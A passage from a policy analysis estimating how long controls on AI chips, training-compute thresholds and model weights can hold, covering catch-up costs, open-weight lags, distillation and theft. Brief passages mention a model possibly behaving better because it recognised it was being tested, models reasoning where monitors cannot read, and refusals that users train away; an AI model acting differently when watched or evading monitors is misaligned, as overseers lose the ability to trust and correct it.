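If the lead keeps changing at the same proportional rate after 2030, and the window closes when the lead falls to three, Rhodium's figures give a closing date in three of the four cases. With a transactional policy and fast Chinese growth, the window closes in 2030. With strict controls and fast growth, the lead shrinks from 12 to 5 in the three years to 2030, a continuous rate of ln(12/5)/3, or 0.29 a year. Going from 5 to 3 then takes ln(5/3)/0.29, or about 1.75 years, so the window closes around 2032. With a transactional policy and slow growth, the rate is only 0.11 a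 year, and the window closes around 2035. With strict controls and slow growth, the lead is still widening in 2030, so these figures give no closing date.

The window for denying China frontier-scale compute therefore probably closes between 2030 and 2035. Stricter enforcement would extend it by about two years if Chinese production grows fast, and by much more if it does not. The range assumes that China has no EUV machines of its own before 2030, that stacked logic does not arrive early, and that American companies can find the electricity to keep building. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks that soon after 2030 China could have its own EUV machines and American companies could run short of electricity, letting China overtake the United States. The early end of the range would then be more likely. If Washington licensed millions of H200s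 a year or stopped policing rented compute, the window could close before 2030, whatever Chinese factories produced.

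## Frontier training runs: a rising record cost and a falling cost to catch up

Developers create an AI model through a training run, in which thousands of chips process text for weeks and gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers it consists of. They measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The European Union, California and New York use that number to decide which models need extra oversight, and California and New York set their threshold at 10^26. Such a threshold worked well while only the biggest runs produced the most capable models, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some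 that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

A run of that size is still hard to hide. An H100 chip can do about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision usual for training. If a developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,500 H100s ninety days. At 1.3 kilowatts each, they draw 42 megawatts, roughly what 35,000 American homes use. Renting them at an assumed $2 per chip per hour would cost about $140 million. A run a hundred times smaller needs only 325 chips, which would fit in an ordinary server room.

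### How a given ability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown's model from the first section explains how quickly the smaller run can replace the larger one. Pilz and colleagues split the cost of an ability into two conversions. An investment of i dollars buys b operations at the hardware prices of the day, so b = f_h(i). Those operations produce a level of performance p that depends on the algorithms of the day, so p = f_a(b). Together they give

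p = f_a(f_h(i))

Over time, the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, which is called the access effect, and the performance achievable with a given investment rises, which is called the performance effect. Training a program to classify 93 percent of the images in a standard test correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 language model cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

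To apply the formula T = ln(R/U) / (g + h), suppose an ability first appears in a run of 10^26 FLOP and a follower has a hundredth of the budget, about $1.4 million. Then R/U is 100, and ln 100 is about 4.6. The growth rate of computing per dollar is g. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which makes g about 0.35 per year. The rate at which better methods reduce the operations needed is h, and estimates of it differ enormously.

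*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, based on the falling price of using open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this estimate with Epoch AI's finding that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, and with a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three figures are similar, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the first concerns the price of use, the second concerns training and the third is a guess.

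At the fast end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixtyfold a year, or by half every two months. The paper tracks the least compute any model had used to reach each level, measures how quickly that minimum fell, and averages the results using subjective weights. Some of that speed may come from distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another that took much more compute to train, and the total leaves out that other model's compute.

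Very small runs have improved much more slowly. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined the public training methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, together they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

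| Basis of the estimate | Yearly fall in operations needed | Years until a hundredth of the budget is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, very small runs | 1.9 times | 4.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, price of use | 3 times | 3.2 |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 2.7 |
| MIRI, cheapest model at each level | 60 times | 1.0 |

In the threefold case, the requirement falls from 10^26 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP after 3.2 years. By then, $1.4 million, which at first bought 10^24 FLOP, buys 3 × 10^24. For someone with a ten-thousandth of the original budget, about $14,000, all the times in the last column double. Faster hardware progress would have a smaller effect. If computing per dollar doubled every year, the threefold case would take 2.6 years instead of 3.2.

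The figure is low for small runs partly because many improvements depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that such methods help little or even do harm in a small run, and help more as the run grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that much of the measured progress in pretraining depends on scale in this way. If so, a follower with a small budget gains less from each year's discoveries than a leader does, which weakens the access effect. But Patel and Han's runs were a hundred thousand times smaller than the follower's first 10^24 FLOP run, so 4.7 years is probably too long for that follower.

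Other evidence suggests that the slower estimates may already be out of date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the prediction error of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Bigger training runs could explain part of this, and the leaders' private methods may take time to reach anyone else. Pilz and colleagues observe that leading developers have stopped publishing most of what they discover, so their methods now spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also warns against trusting specific numbers. The evidence fits a range of one to three years for a well-informed follower with a hundredth of the budget to catch up.

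### Laws that count operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, and it lets officials check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, adds that Illinois has followed this approach.

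GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the figures Pilz and colleagues use. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than thirty such models, according to the Longterm Wiki, a secondary source. At that rate, the count doubled about every five and a half months.

Outsiders can't reliably count the models above 10^26, because developers usually keep their training compute secret. Even a careful guess can be far off. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about as much computing as 50,000 H100s could supply in one run. He halved that estimate after Anthropic's disclosure in McCandlish's statement.

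McCandlish said that the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. It expects the change to affect it more than most of its rivals because it believes it trains more efficiently. That expected burden makes its request better evidence than the usual lobbying, though Anthropic already has the staff and procedures to comply.

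Lowering the threshold tenfold would help for only 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3) if the operations needed for a given ability fall threefold a year, and for only seven months if they fall sixtyfold a year. Officials had to keep raising the MTOPS limit on supercomputers as machines improved, whereas a threshold on training operations has to keep falling to cover the same ability. Each lower threshold also covers more developers, many of whom make ordinary products.

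Any compute threshold set for general-purpose models would miss some specialised ones. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, an early AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train. That is a millionth of California's threshold, and one H100 could do the work in three days. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could play a large part in developing biological weapons.

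California officials are already considering rules that depend less on size. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) proposes baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development, and power to order emergency shutdowns. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. These are recommendations, which legislators would have to turn into law.

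### Computing that the thresholds miss

A developer first pretrains a model to predict text, then usually improves it through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems or writing working code. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that when European officials drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute. Developers now rely much more on later stages and on synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. Regulators' formulas often leave out both.

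Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 show how much those later stages can add. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly identical pretraining scores but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a broad ability index. A third model, o3, scored 149 with almost no further improvement in pretraining. For comparison, Anthropic's upgrade from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 in 2026 added 4.7 points.

Counting the later stages of training would make a threshold fairer, but it would not solve the problem with setting it at 10^26. According to backslashN, McCandlish's statement already covered reinforcement learning, so most of the year's Claude models were below 10^26 even with that stage counted.

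Developers can also shift some computing from training to use. The models o1 and o3 work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so part of their advantage over GPT-4o came from extra computing at run time. A threshold based on training computing doesn't count this, so someone with many chips can get better answers from a model than you would expect from its training total. Someone with few chips may be unable to use the model's full ability.

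Spreading a training run over many sites doesn't reduce its total compute, so the developer still has the same legal duties, but nobody has to build a single large, visible data centre. The American rule on rented chips requires a licence only above the equivalent of about 760 H100s in one data centre or linked group. To complete a 10^26 run in ninety days without a licence, a customer would need about 43 rentals of that size from unconnected providers. The chips would have to exchange results over ordinary internet links, which are far slower than the connections inside a data centre.

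A 10^24 run is much easier. One rental just under the limit could finish it in less than six weeks, without linking distant sites. If progress cuts the compute needed for a given run threefold each year, a 10^26 run will fit in one ninety-day rental in about 3.4 years. If the cut is sixtyfold, it will fit in eleven months. The rental rule can therefore help keep the largest runs scarce, but it won't stop someone from repeating an old one.

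### Pacing the frontier by perplexity

OpenAI's leaders want to judge a model by how well it has learned rather than by how much computing its training used. On 22 November 2026 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed limits based partly on perplexity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes perplexity as a gauge of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always assigns the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

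Under Pachocki's plan, laboratories would adopt common limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader case for such limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Perplexity has an advantage over counting operations because it falls when a new method lets a model learn more from the same computing, while the operation count stays the same. Pachocki also argues that perplexity covers many abilities in one number, that it does not reach a maximum as scores on ordinary tests do, and that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that may carry more risk.

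Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published the same data for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. Its models' loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and to 0.225 for an unreleased model from November 2026. But he thinks loss is more useful as a research tool than as a limit, for three reasons.

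The first objection is that a limit on loss misses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on the ability index, compared with o3's 149. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and let the more capable model through. This is his best-supported objection, because it rests on OpenAI's own loss figures and the same pattern appears among Anthropic's models.

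He also argues that developers could make the loss look worse, for example by changing how they end pretraining or adding a second goal to it. They would give up almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. Hiding a finished product's ability is harder, because the company must either sell something worse or lie to its auditors.

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model bad behaviour. In the company's automated audits, the larger of its four current models behaved better, with misconduct scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. That evidence is thin because it covers four models from one company, and Kaplan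 acknowledges that the largest was also the best at recognising tests, so it may have behaved better because it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretraining lets a model do more of its reasoning where monitors cannot read it, and Kaplan accepts that this happens.

He would keep loss as an early warning and also measure the finished model's ability, its skill at evading monitors and how much it speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would do some of the testing, and companies would wait some days before using a new model to help develop others. More measures would make the system harder to cheat but give companies more to argue about. Even the simplest version would need a shared test, because OpenAI measures its loss on its own computer code.

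### Why the largest runs may stay scarce

Falling costs alone do not let followers reach the frontier, because the leaders keep spending more. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to the Longterm Wiki. Computing per dollar grows only about 1.4-fold a year, so a follower with a fixed budget falls behind by a factor of about three every year. Better algorithms do not close this gap because they help both leaders and followers.

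Nesov used the same argument to answer backslashN, who feared that Anthropic's disclosure had undermined plans for an international agreement based on monitoring large clusters. He pointed out that McCandlish's statement covered only "most" models. The largest, Fable and its twin Mythos, may have taken more than 10^26, and Nesov guesses 3 × 10^26 for the first Fable. He expects Anthropic's next generation to take about 1.5 × 10^27. If the record had grown 4.4-fold a year since GPT-4 passed 10^25 in March 2023, it would now be at least 2.6 × 10^27, so even his guess for the next generation is below that trend. Another commenter still thought secret projects would be easier than the plan's designers had assumed.

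Kaplan's view weakens this argument. He thinks a developer who set no limits on its research could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Many countries could already carry out a run of that size. Huawei's Horinger site, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, could in theory finish one in about five weeks, though DeepSeek's failure to complete a run on Huawei's chips suggests this would be harder in practice.

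But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need vast amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic's yearly budget would pay for nearly 300 runs of 10^26 at $140 million each. The scarce input at the frontier is therefore increasingly a developer's whole supply of compute, and a rule that examines one run at a time can miss most of it.

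### Separate estimates for the two targets

The window for controlling who reaches the frontier is still open and depends mainly on chips. The hardware estimate puts China's chance of matching American developers between 2030 and 2035, though it could come before 2030 if Chinese developers learn better algorithms quickly. A group with a fixed budget won't catch up while the frontier keeps moving.

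The leaders cannot raise their spending this fast for long. If Anthropic's compute bill kept quadrupling each year, it would reach about $640 billion a year in late 2028 and $2.6 trillion in 2029, roughly the size of Italy's economy. Slower growth would let large companies and governments narrow the gap, but small groups would remain far behind as long as better algorithms helped everyone equally. But an agreed pause would give followers outside the agreement a fixed target, which those with a hundredth of the leaders' budget could reach in one to three years.

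The window is much shorter when the target is a fixed capability. If a capability first took a training run of 10^26 FLOP in December 2026, the cost of matching it would fall to $1.4 million between December 2027 and early 2030. On the same assumptions, the cost would fall to $14,000 between early 2029 and spring 2033, or later if the best methods work poorly in small runs. These dates assume that the follower has to train a model from scratch, which becomes unnecessary once a developer releases the weights of a comparable model.

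## Model weights: the months between a closed model and an open equal

A training run may occupy thousands of chips for months, but it produces a file of model weights that can be copied. Anyone with a copy can skip the training and needs only enough chips to run the model. The largest open-weight model of mid-2026, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). At four bits each, they would fill about 1.4 terabytes, which a gigabit internet connection can transfer in a little over three hours.

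The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send questions over the internet, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies, as with PGP. The developer permanently gives up all of these options, as the British government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

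Published models have some protection because developers train them to refuse harmful requests. But users can train the refusals away, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a study in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by accident. Licences are also hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used the company's models for Chinese military purposes.

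For model weights, the requirement R is one copy. The uncontrolled supply U is zero until an equally good model becomes openly available, then jumps to as many copies as people want, so the growth rates in the formula are of little use. The window lasts from the release of a closed model until the appearance of an open one that can do the same things.

### The lag in months

Researchers usually take an open model's score on a test, find the first closed model that did as well, and count the months between the two releases. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than fifty tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a similar index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

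Other comparisons measure particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes results for hacking and for understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. AISI also tests hacking, using short problems and long simulated attacks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, combines sixteen tests from five fields.

| Comparison | Test | Lag in months | Date | Measured by |
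|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open behind closed | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 | October 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Open behind closed | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open behind closed | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 | June 2026 | yaroslavvb |
| Open behind closed | Hacking exercises | 4 to 7 | July 2026 | AISI |
| Open behind closed | Furniture photographs | About 7 | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
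| Open behind closed | Hacking index | 6 to 7 | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind American | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind American | Sixteen tests | About 8 | May 2026 | CAISI |
| One consumer graphics card behind the frontier | General performance | 12 or less | August 2025 | Epoch AI |

The lag has shrunk over the longer run. Özcan and colleagues cite Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and AISI measured 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. But the lag on the general index did not narrow further between late 2025 and the spring of 2026.

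The figure for consumer graphics cards is the oldest in the table, but newer scores are consistent with it. In February 2026 Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Epoch AI lists as having 35 billion weights, scored 144.9 on the general index. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 ten months earlier. At four bits each, 35 billion weights take up about 17.5 gigabytes, which fits in the 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory on an expensive gaming card. Compressing a model that far reduces its accuracy somewhat, so the true lag is probably closer to a year.

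Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". That finding is compatible with these lags because the report compares scores, and a small difference in score can take months to make up. On Epoch AI's index, the four-month lag of early 2026 amounted to only eight points.

### One model, three answers

The measured gap between DeepSeek's V4 model, which CAISI tested in April 2026, and the leading American models depends heavily on the test. V4 was about two months behind by DeepSeek's own published results, five months behind on AISI's short hacking problems, and eight months behind on CAISI's full set of tests.

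CAISI's scores suggest a reason, since V4 nearly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a well-known set of science questions but fell far behind on two tests whose questions are not public.

| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
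| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

Developers choose which results to publish, and their training data may include public test questions or close imitations of them. Private tests are harder to prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of seventeen tests, found that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

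The lag also depends on the length of the task. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind on AISI's short hacking problems but nearly seven months behind in a simulated attack that would take a human expert about twenty hours. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such exercises. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Much real work, harmful or not, consists of long tasks, so the longer lag is probably the better guide to what people can do with an open model.

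The reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how misleading a single ranking can be. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the model beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one ranking of website-building skill. On Epoch AI's general index, it scored 158, a level GPT-5.5 had reached about three months earlier.

The British and American institutes then tested K3's hacking skill. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In a separate test on 41 known software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

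A model that is months behind may still be good enough for a particular misuse. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-run company would be a harder target. Epoch AI reported in October that a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

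### Training and publishing

An open equal can come from a developer who independently trains a comparable model and then publishes it. Epoch AI's estimates show that this can take much less computing once others have reached a similar level. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and scored 148.2 on the general index. GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier, after a training run that Epoch AI speculatively estimates at 6.6 × 10^25 operations. By these estimates, K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the computing.

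A shortage of computing power still holds Chinese developers back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July that China trailed the United States by 6 to 18 months, mainly because of this shortage and not a lack of talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). His range is longer than most measured lags, perhaps because he was judging the whole industry or allowing for models that American companies had not yet released.

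Publishing weights is a business decision that companies can reverse. Meta, once the best-known American publisher of open weights, offered its Muse Spark model in April 2026 only as an online service, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen3-Max in 2025. The strongest open models now come from a handful of Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Publication is therefore a chokepoint of a sort, but Beijing controls it, as it does the supply of drone parts. If the Chinese government told those companies to keep their best weights private, open models could fall many more months behind the best closed models, even if Chinese models fell no further behind.

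### Theft

A thief gets a model's full ability at once, however long it would have taken him to train one. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five security levels by the attacker that each should be able to stop:

- Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop skilled professionals who make a modest, opportunistic attempt.
- Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.
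- Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states' intelligence services.
- Level 5 should stop those services' highest-priority operations.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had adopted protections meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. It did not claim they would stop a sophisticated state that targeted it specifically. These protections are close to RAND's third security level, while the states with the most to gain from a frontier model fall under the fourth and fifth.

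The effect of a theft or leak depends on who gets the weights. An intelligence service would probably keep a stolen model to itself, so the window for control would close only for that government, whereas a public leak closes it for everyone. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

### Distillation

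A developer who cannot get a rival's weights can still distil the rival's model by sending it a great many questions and training on the replies. Companies routinely distil their own models. The American complaint is that Chinese companies distil competitors' models, using false accounts or intermediaries that hide who is asking.

Anthropic has made the most detailed allegations. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a study by the Washington think tank SCSP, compiles the company's disclosures of February and June 2026. Anthropic alleged that four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 28.8 million to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

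By September, Anthropic's count had risen to nearly 200 million exchanges, which it linked to suspected campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). At a thousand words per exchange, that would be about 200 billion words. Pretraining uses trillions, but 200 billion words from a frontier model would be a very large supply for the later stages of training. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

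It is much less clear how far distillation explains the quality of Chinese models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's work to make K3. Researchers interviewed in Shen's (2026) *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* said that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats the model's weak hacking results as support for the accusation, but a company that trained its own model on little hacking material would get the same results. SCSP accepts that test scores alone cannot distinguish home-grown progress from copying.

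Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models harder to distil, which seems to have had some effect. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who partly blamed the new safeguards. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, the company says, a new design that lets it match models three or four times its size. If the company is right, the delay also gave Z.ai a reason to find a method that needs fewer weights.

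Moonshot looked for another supplier and began distilling models from Google and Meta, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* describes many other Chinese companies distilling Gemini. Answers from frontier models are partly interchangeable, so two companies' refusal does little while other companies' models can still be distilled. A common restriction is possible because the suppliers are still few and all American.

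The News International reports that DeepSeek's researchers privately estimated in October that their lag behind the American frontier, then three to six months, would grow to nine months if they lost distillation altogether. The estimate reached the press second-hand, but the researchers made it for their own use and had little reason to exaggerate.

Chinese developers face a second delay from the November 2026 rule on rented chips. Moonshot, which trains on computers abroad, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. With yearly releases, the newest model available to customers would be six months old on average, instead of three. Z.ai is less exposed because it has started to use its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

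These estimates all assume that American developers continue at full speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how the gap would change if American companies agreed to slow down. They separate what Chinese developers can do themselves from what they get from the United States, such as smuggled chips and the answers of American models, which they use to train their own models (distillation). They single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to stop. A developer that depends on distillation would also slow down if the models it copies stopped improving, but one with its own chips and methods could overtake the American companies.

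### Washington's brief attempt at control

The American government considered restricting open weights and decided against it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for a review, and in July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. It recommended that officials watch for growing risks and be ready to act.

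In January 2025 the department tried to control closed weights instead. Its AI diffusion rule would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted models whose weights were already public, and any closed model less powerful than the best public one. Each strong open release would therefore have exempted more closed models, much as each generation of ordinary computers had raised the lower bound of controllability.

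The control on weights never had a test, because the Trump administration dropped the rule two days before most of it would have applied.

Current policy leaves open models largely alone. The White House's voluntary framework for checking the hacking abilities of certain closed frontier models reportedly does not cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). The European Union's voluntary code of practice covers both kinds. Because nobody can monitor a model once people have downloaded it, the code asks developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release.

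### Openness and release by tiers

Open weights have advantages. A hospital or a bank can run an open model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to its work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires the weights. Özcan and colleagues add that open models help people in many countries take part in AI development, though they concede that direct evidence of the economic benefit is limited.

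Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers is harder to settle. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can. The case for openness is strongest where defenders can act quickly on what a model finds, and weakest where they depend on slow repairs to old equipment.

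Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release as an alternative to publishing everything or nothing. Developers would first assess a model's risks and publish its weights only if there was credible evidence that people could manage those risks. They would restrict or withhold more dangerous models. The assessment would be of little use unless assessors examined the model with its refusals removed, because some users will remove them.

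The main difficulty is getting every capable developer to agree. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. An American or European scheme would not bind the Chinese companies that publish the best open models. If Western developers reached a new ability first, the scheme could still delay its spread, but only for about as long as the Chinese companies took to catch up.

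### What a holder of the weights still needs

A downloaded model needs chips to run. Storing Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes would fill the memory of eighteen H100s, and running the model would take more. Renting eighteen would cost $36 an hour at $2 per chip per hour, the rate assumed for training runs above.

The need for eighteen chips would stop few misusers, because those chips can serve many users at once and anyone can pay a company that already runs the model. At advertised prices, AISI's long simulated attack cost about $46 per attempt with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4, compared with $85 for the closed Claude models used for comparison. Somebody who needed a hundred attempts could afford them with either open model.

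Compute is a much tighter limit on using a model at large scale, such as running huge numbers of AI agents on research or serving a whole country. Huawei's Horinger site has roughly a fourteenth of the chips of Colossus 2, so it can run about a fourteenth as many copies of a model. A government that stole the best American model would still be short of chips to run it on, so chip controls keep some of their value after control of the weights has failed.

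### When an open equal will arrive

If a new ability first appears in a closed American model in December 2026, an open model would match its scores in April 2027, based on the four-month lag on the general index. Based on the lags on hacking and furniture assembly, the match would come in June or July, and based on those on private tests, between August and October. DeepSeek forecasts a lag of nine months without distillation, which would mean September.

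The later dates are more useful for judging misuse, because private tests and long tasks are closer to real work. The most likely time for an open model to match the ability in practice is therefore June to October 2027. A model that runs on one consumer graphics card should follow around the end of that year. All these dates, except possibly the last, come before a small group could expect to afford its own training run for the same ability.

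If Google and Meta also block distillation and the rule on rented chips holds, October is more likely than June. A leak would close the window the same day, while an order from Beijing to stop publishing weights could keep it open well into 2028, even if Chinese companies caught up on schedule.

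## What the eight cases share and where they differ

An open model now matches a new closed one within months. By contrast, controls on supercomputers, centrifuges, encryption and large drones each held for at least ten years, and two for forty or more.

| Controlled input | Control began | Stopped binding, or current state | Years | Main route of erosion | What stayed controllable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
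| Fast computers | 1949 | 1999 | 50 | Faster ordinary machines, then clusters | Some computers for battlefield use |
| Centrifuge know-how | 1960 | 1970–1990 | 10–30 | Rising industrial skill | More advanced centrifuges |
| Encryption in commercial products | About 1950 | About 1990 | 40 | Published methods and copied software | For a time, network equipment for foreign governments |
| Large armed drones | 1987 | 2014 | 27 | New suppliers | Some cameras, engines and autopilots |
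| Synthetic DNA | 2009 | Partly working | 17 so far | Sellers who do not screen | Orders at companies that screen |
| Advanced AI chips | 2022 | Working, probably until 2030–2035 | 4 so far | Chinese production, smuggling and rental | Chipmaking machines, large data centres |
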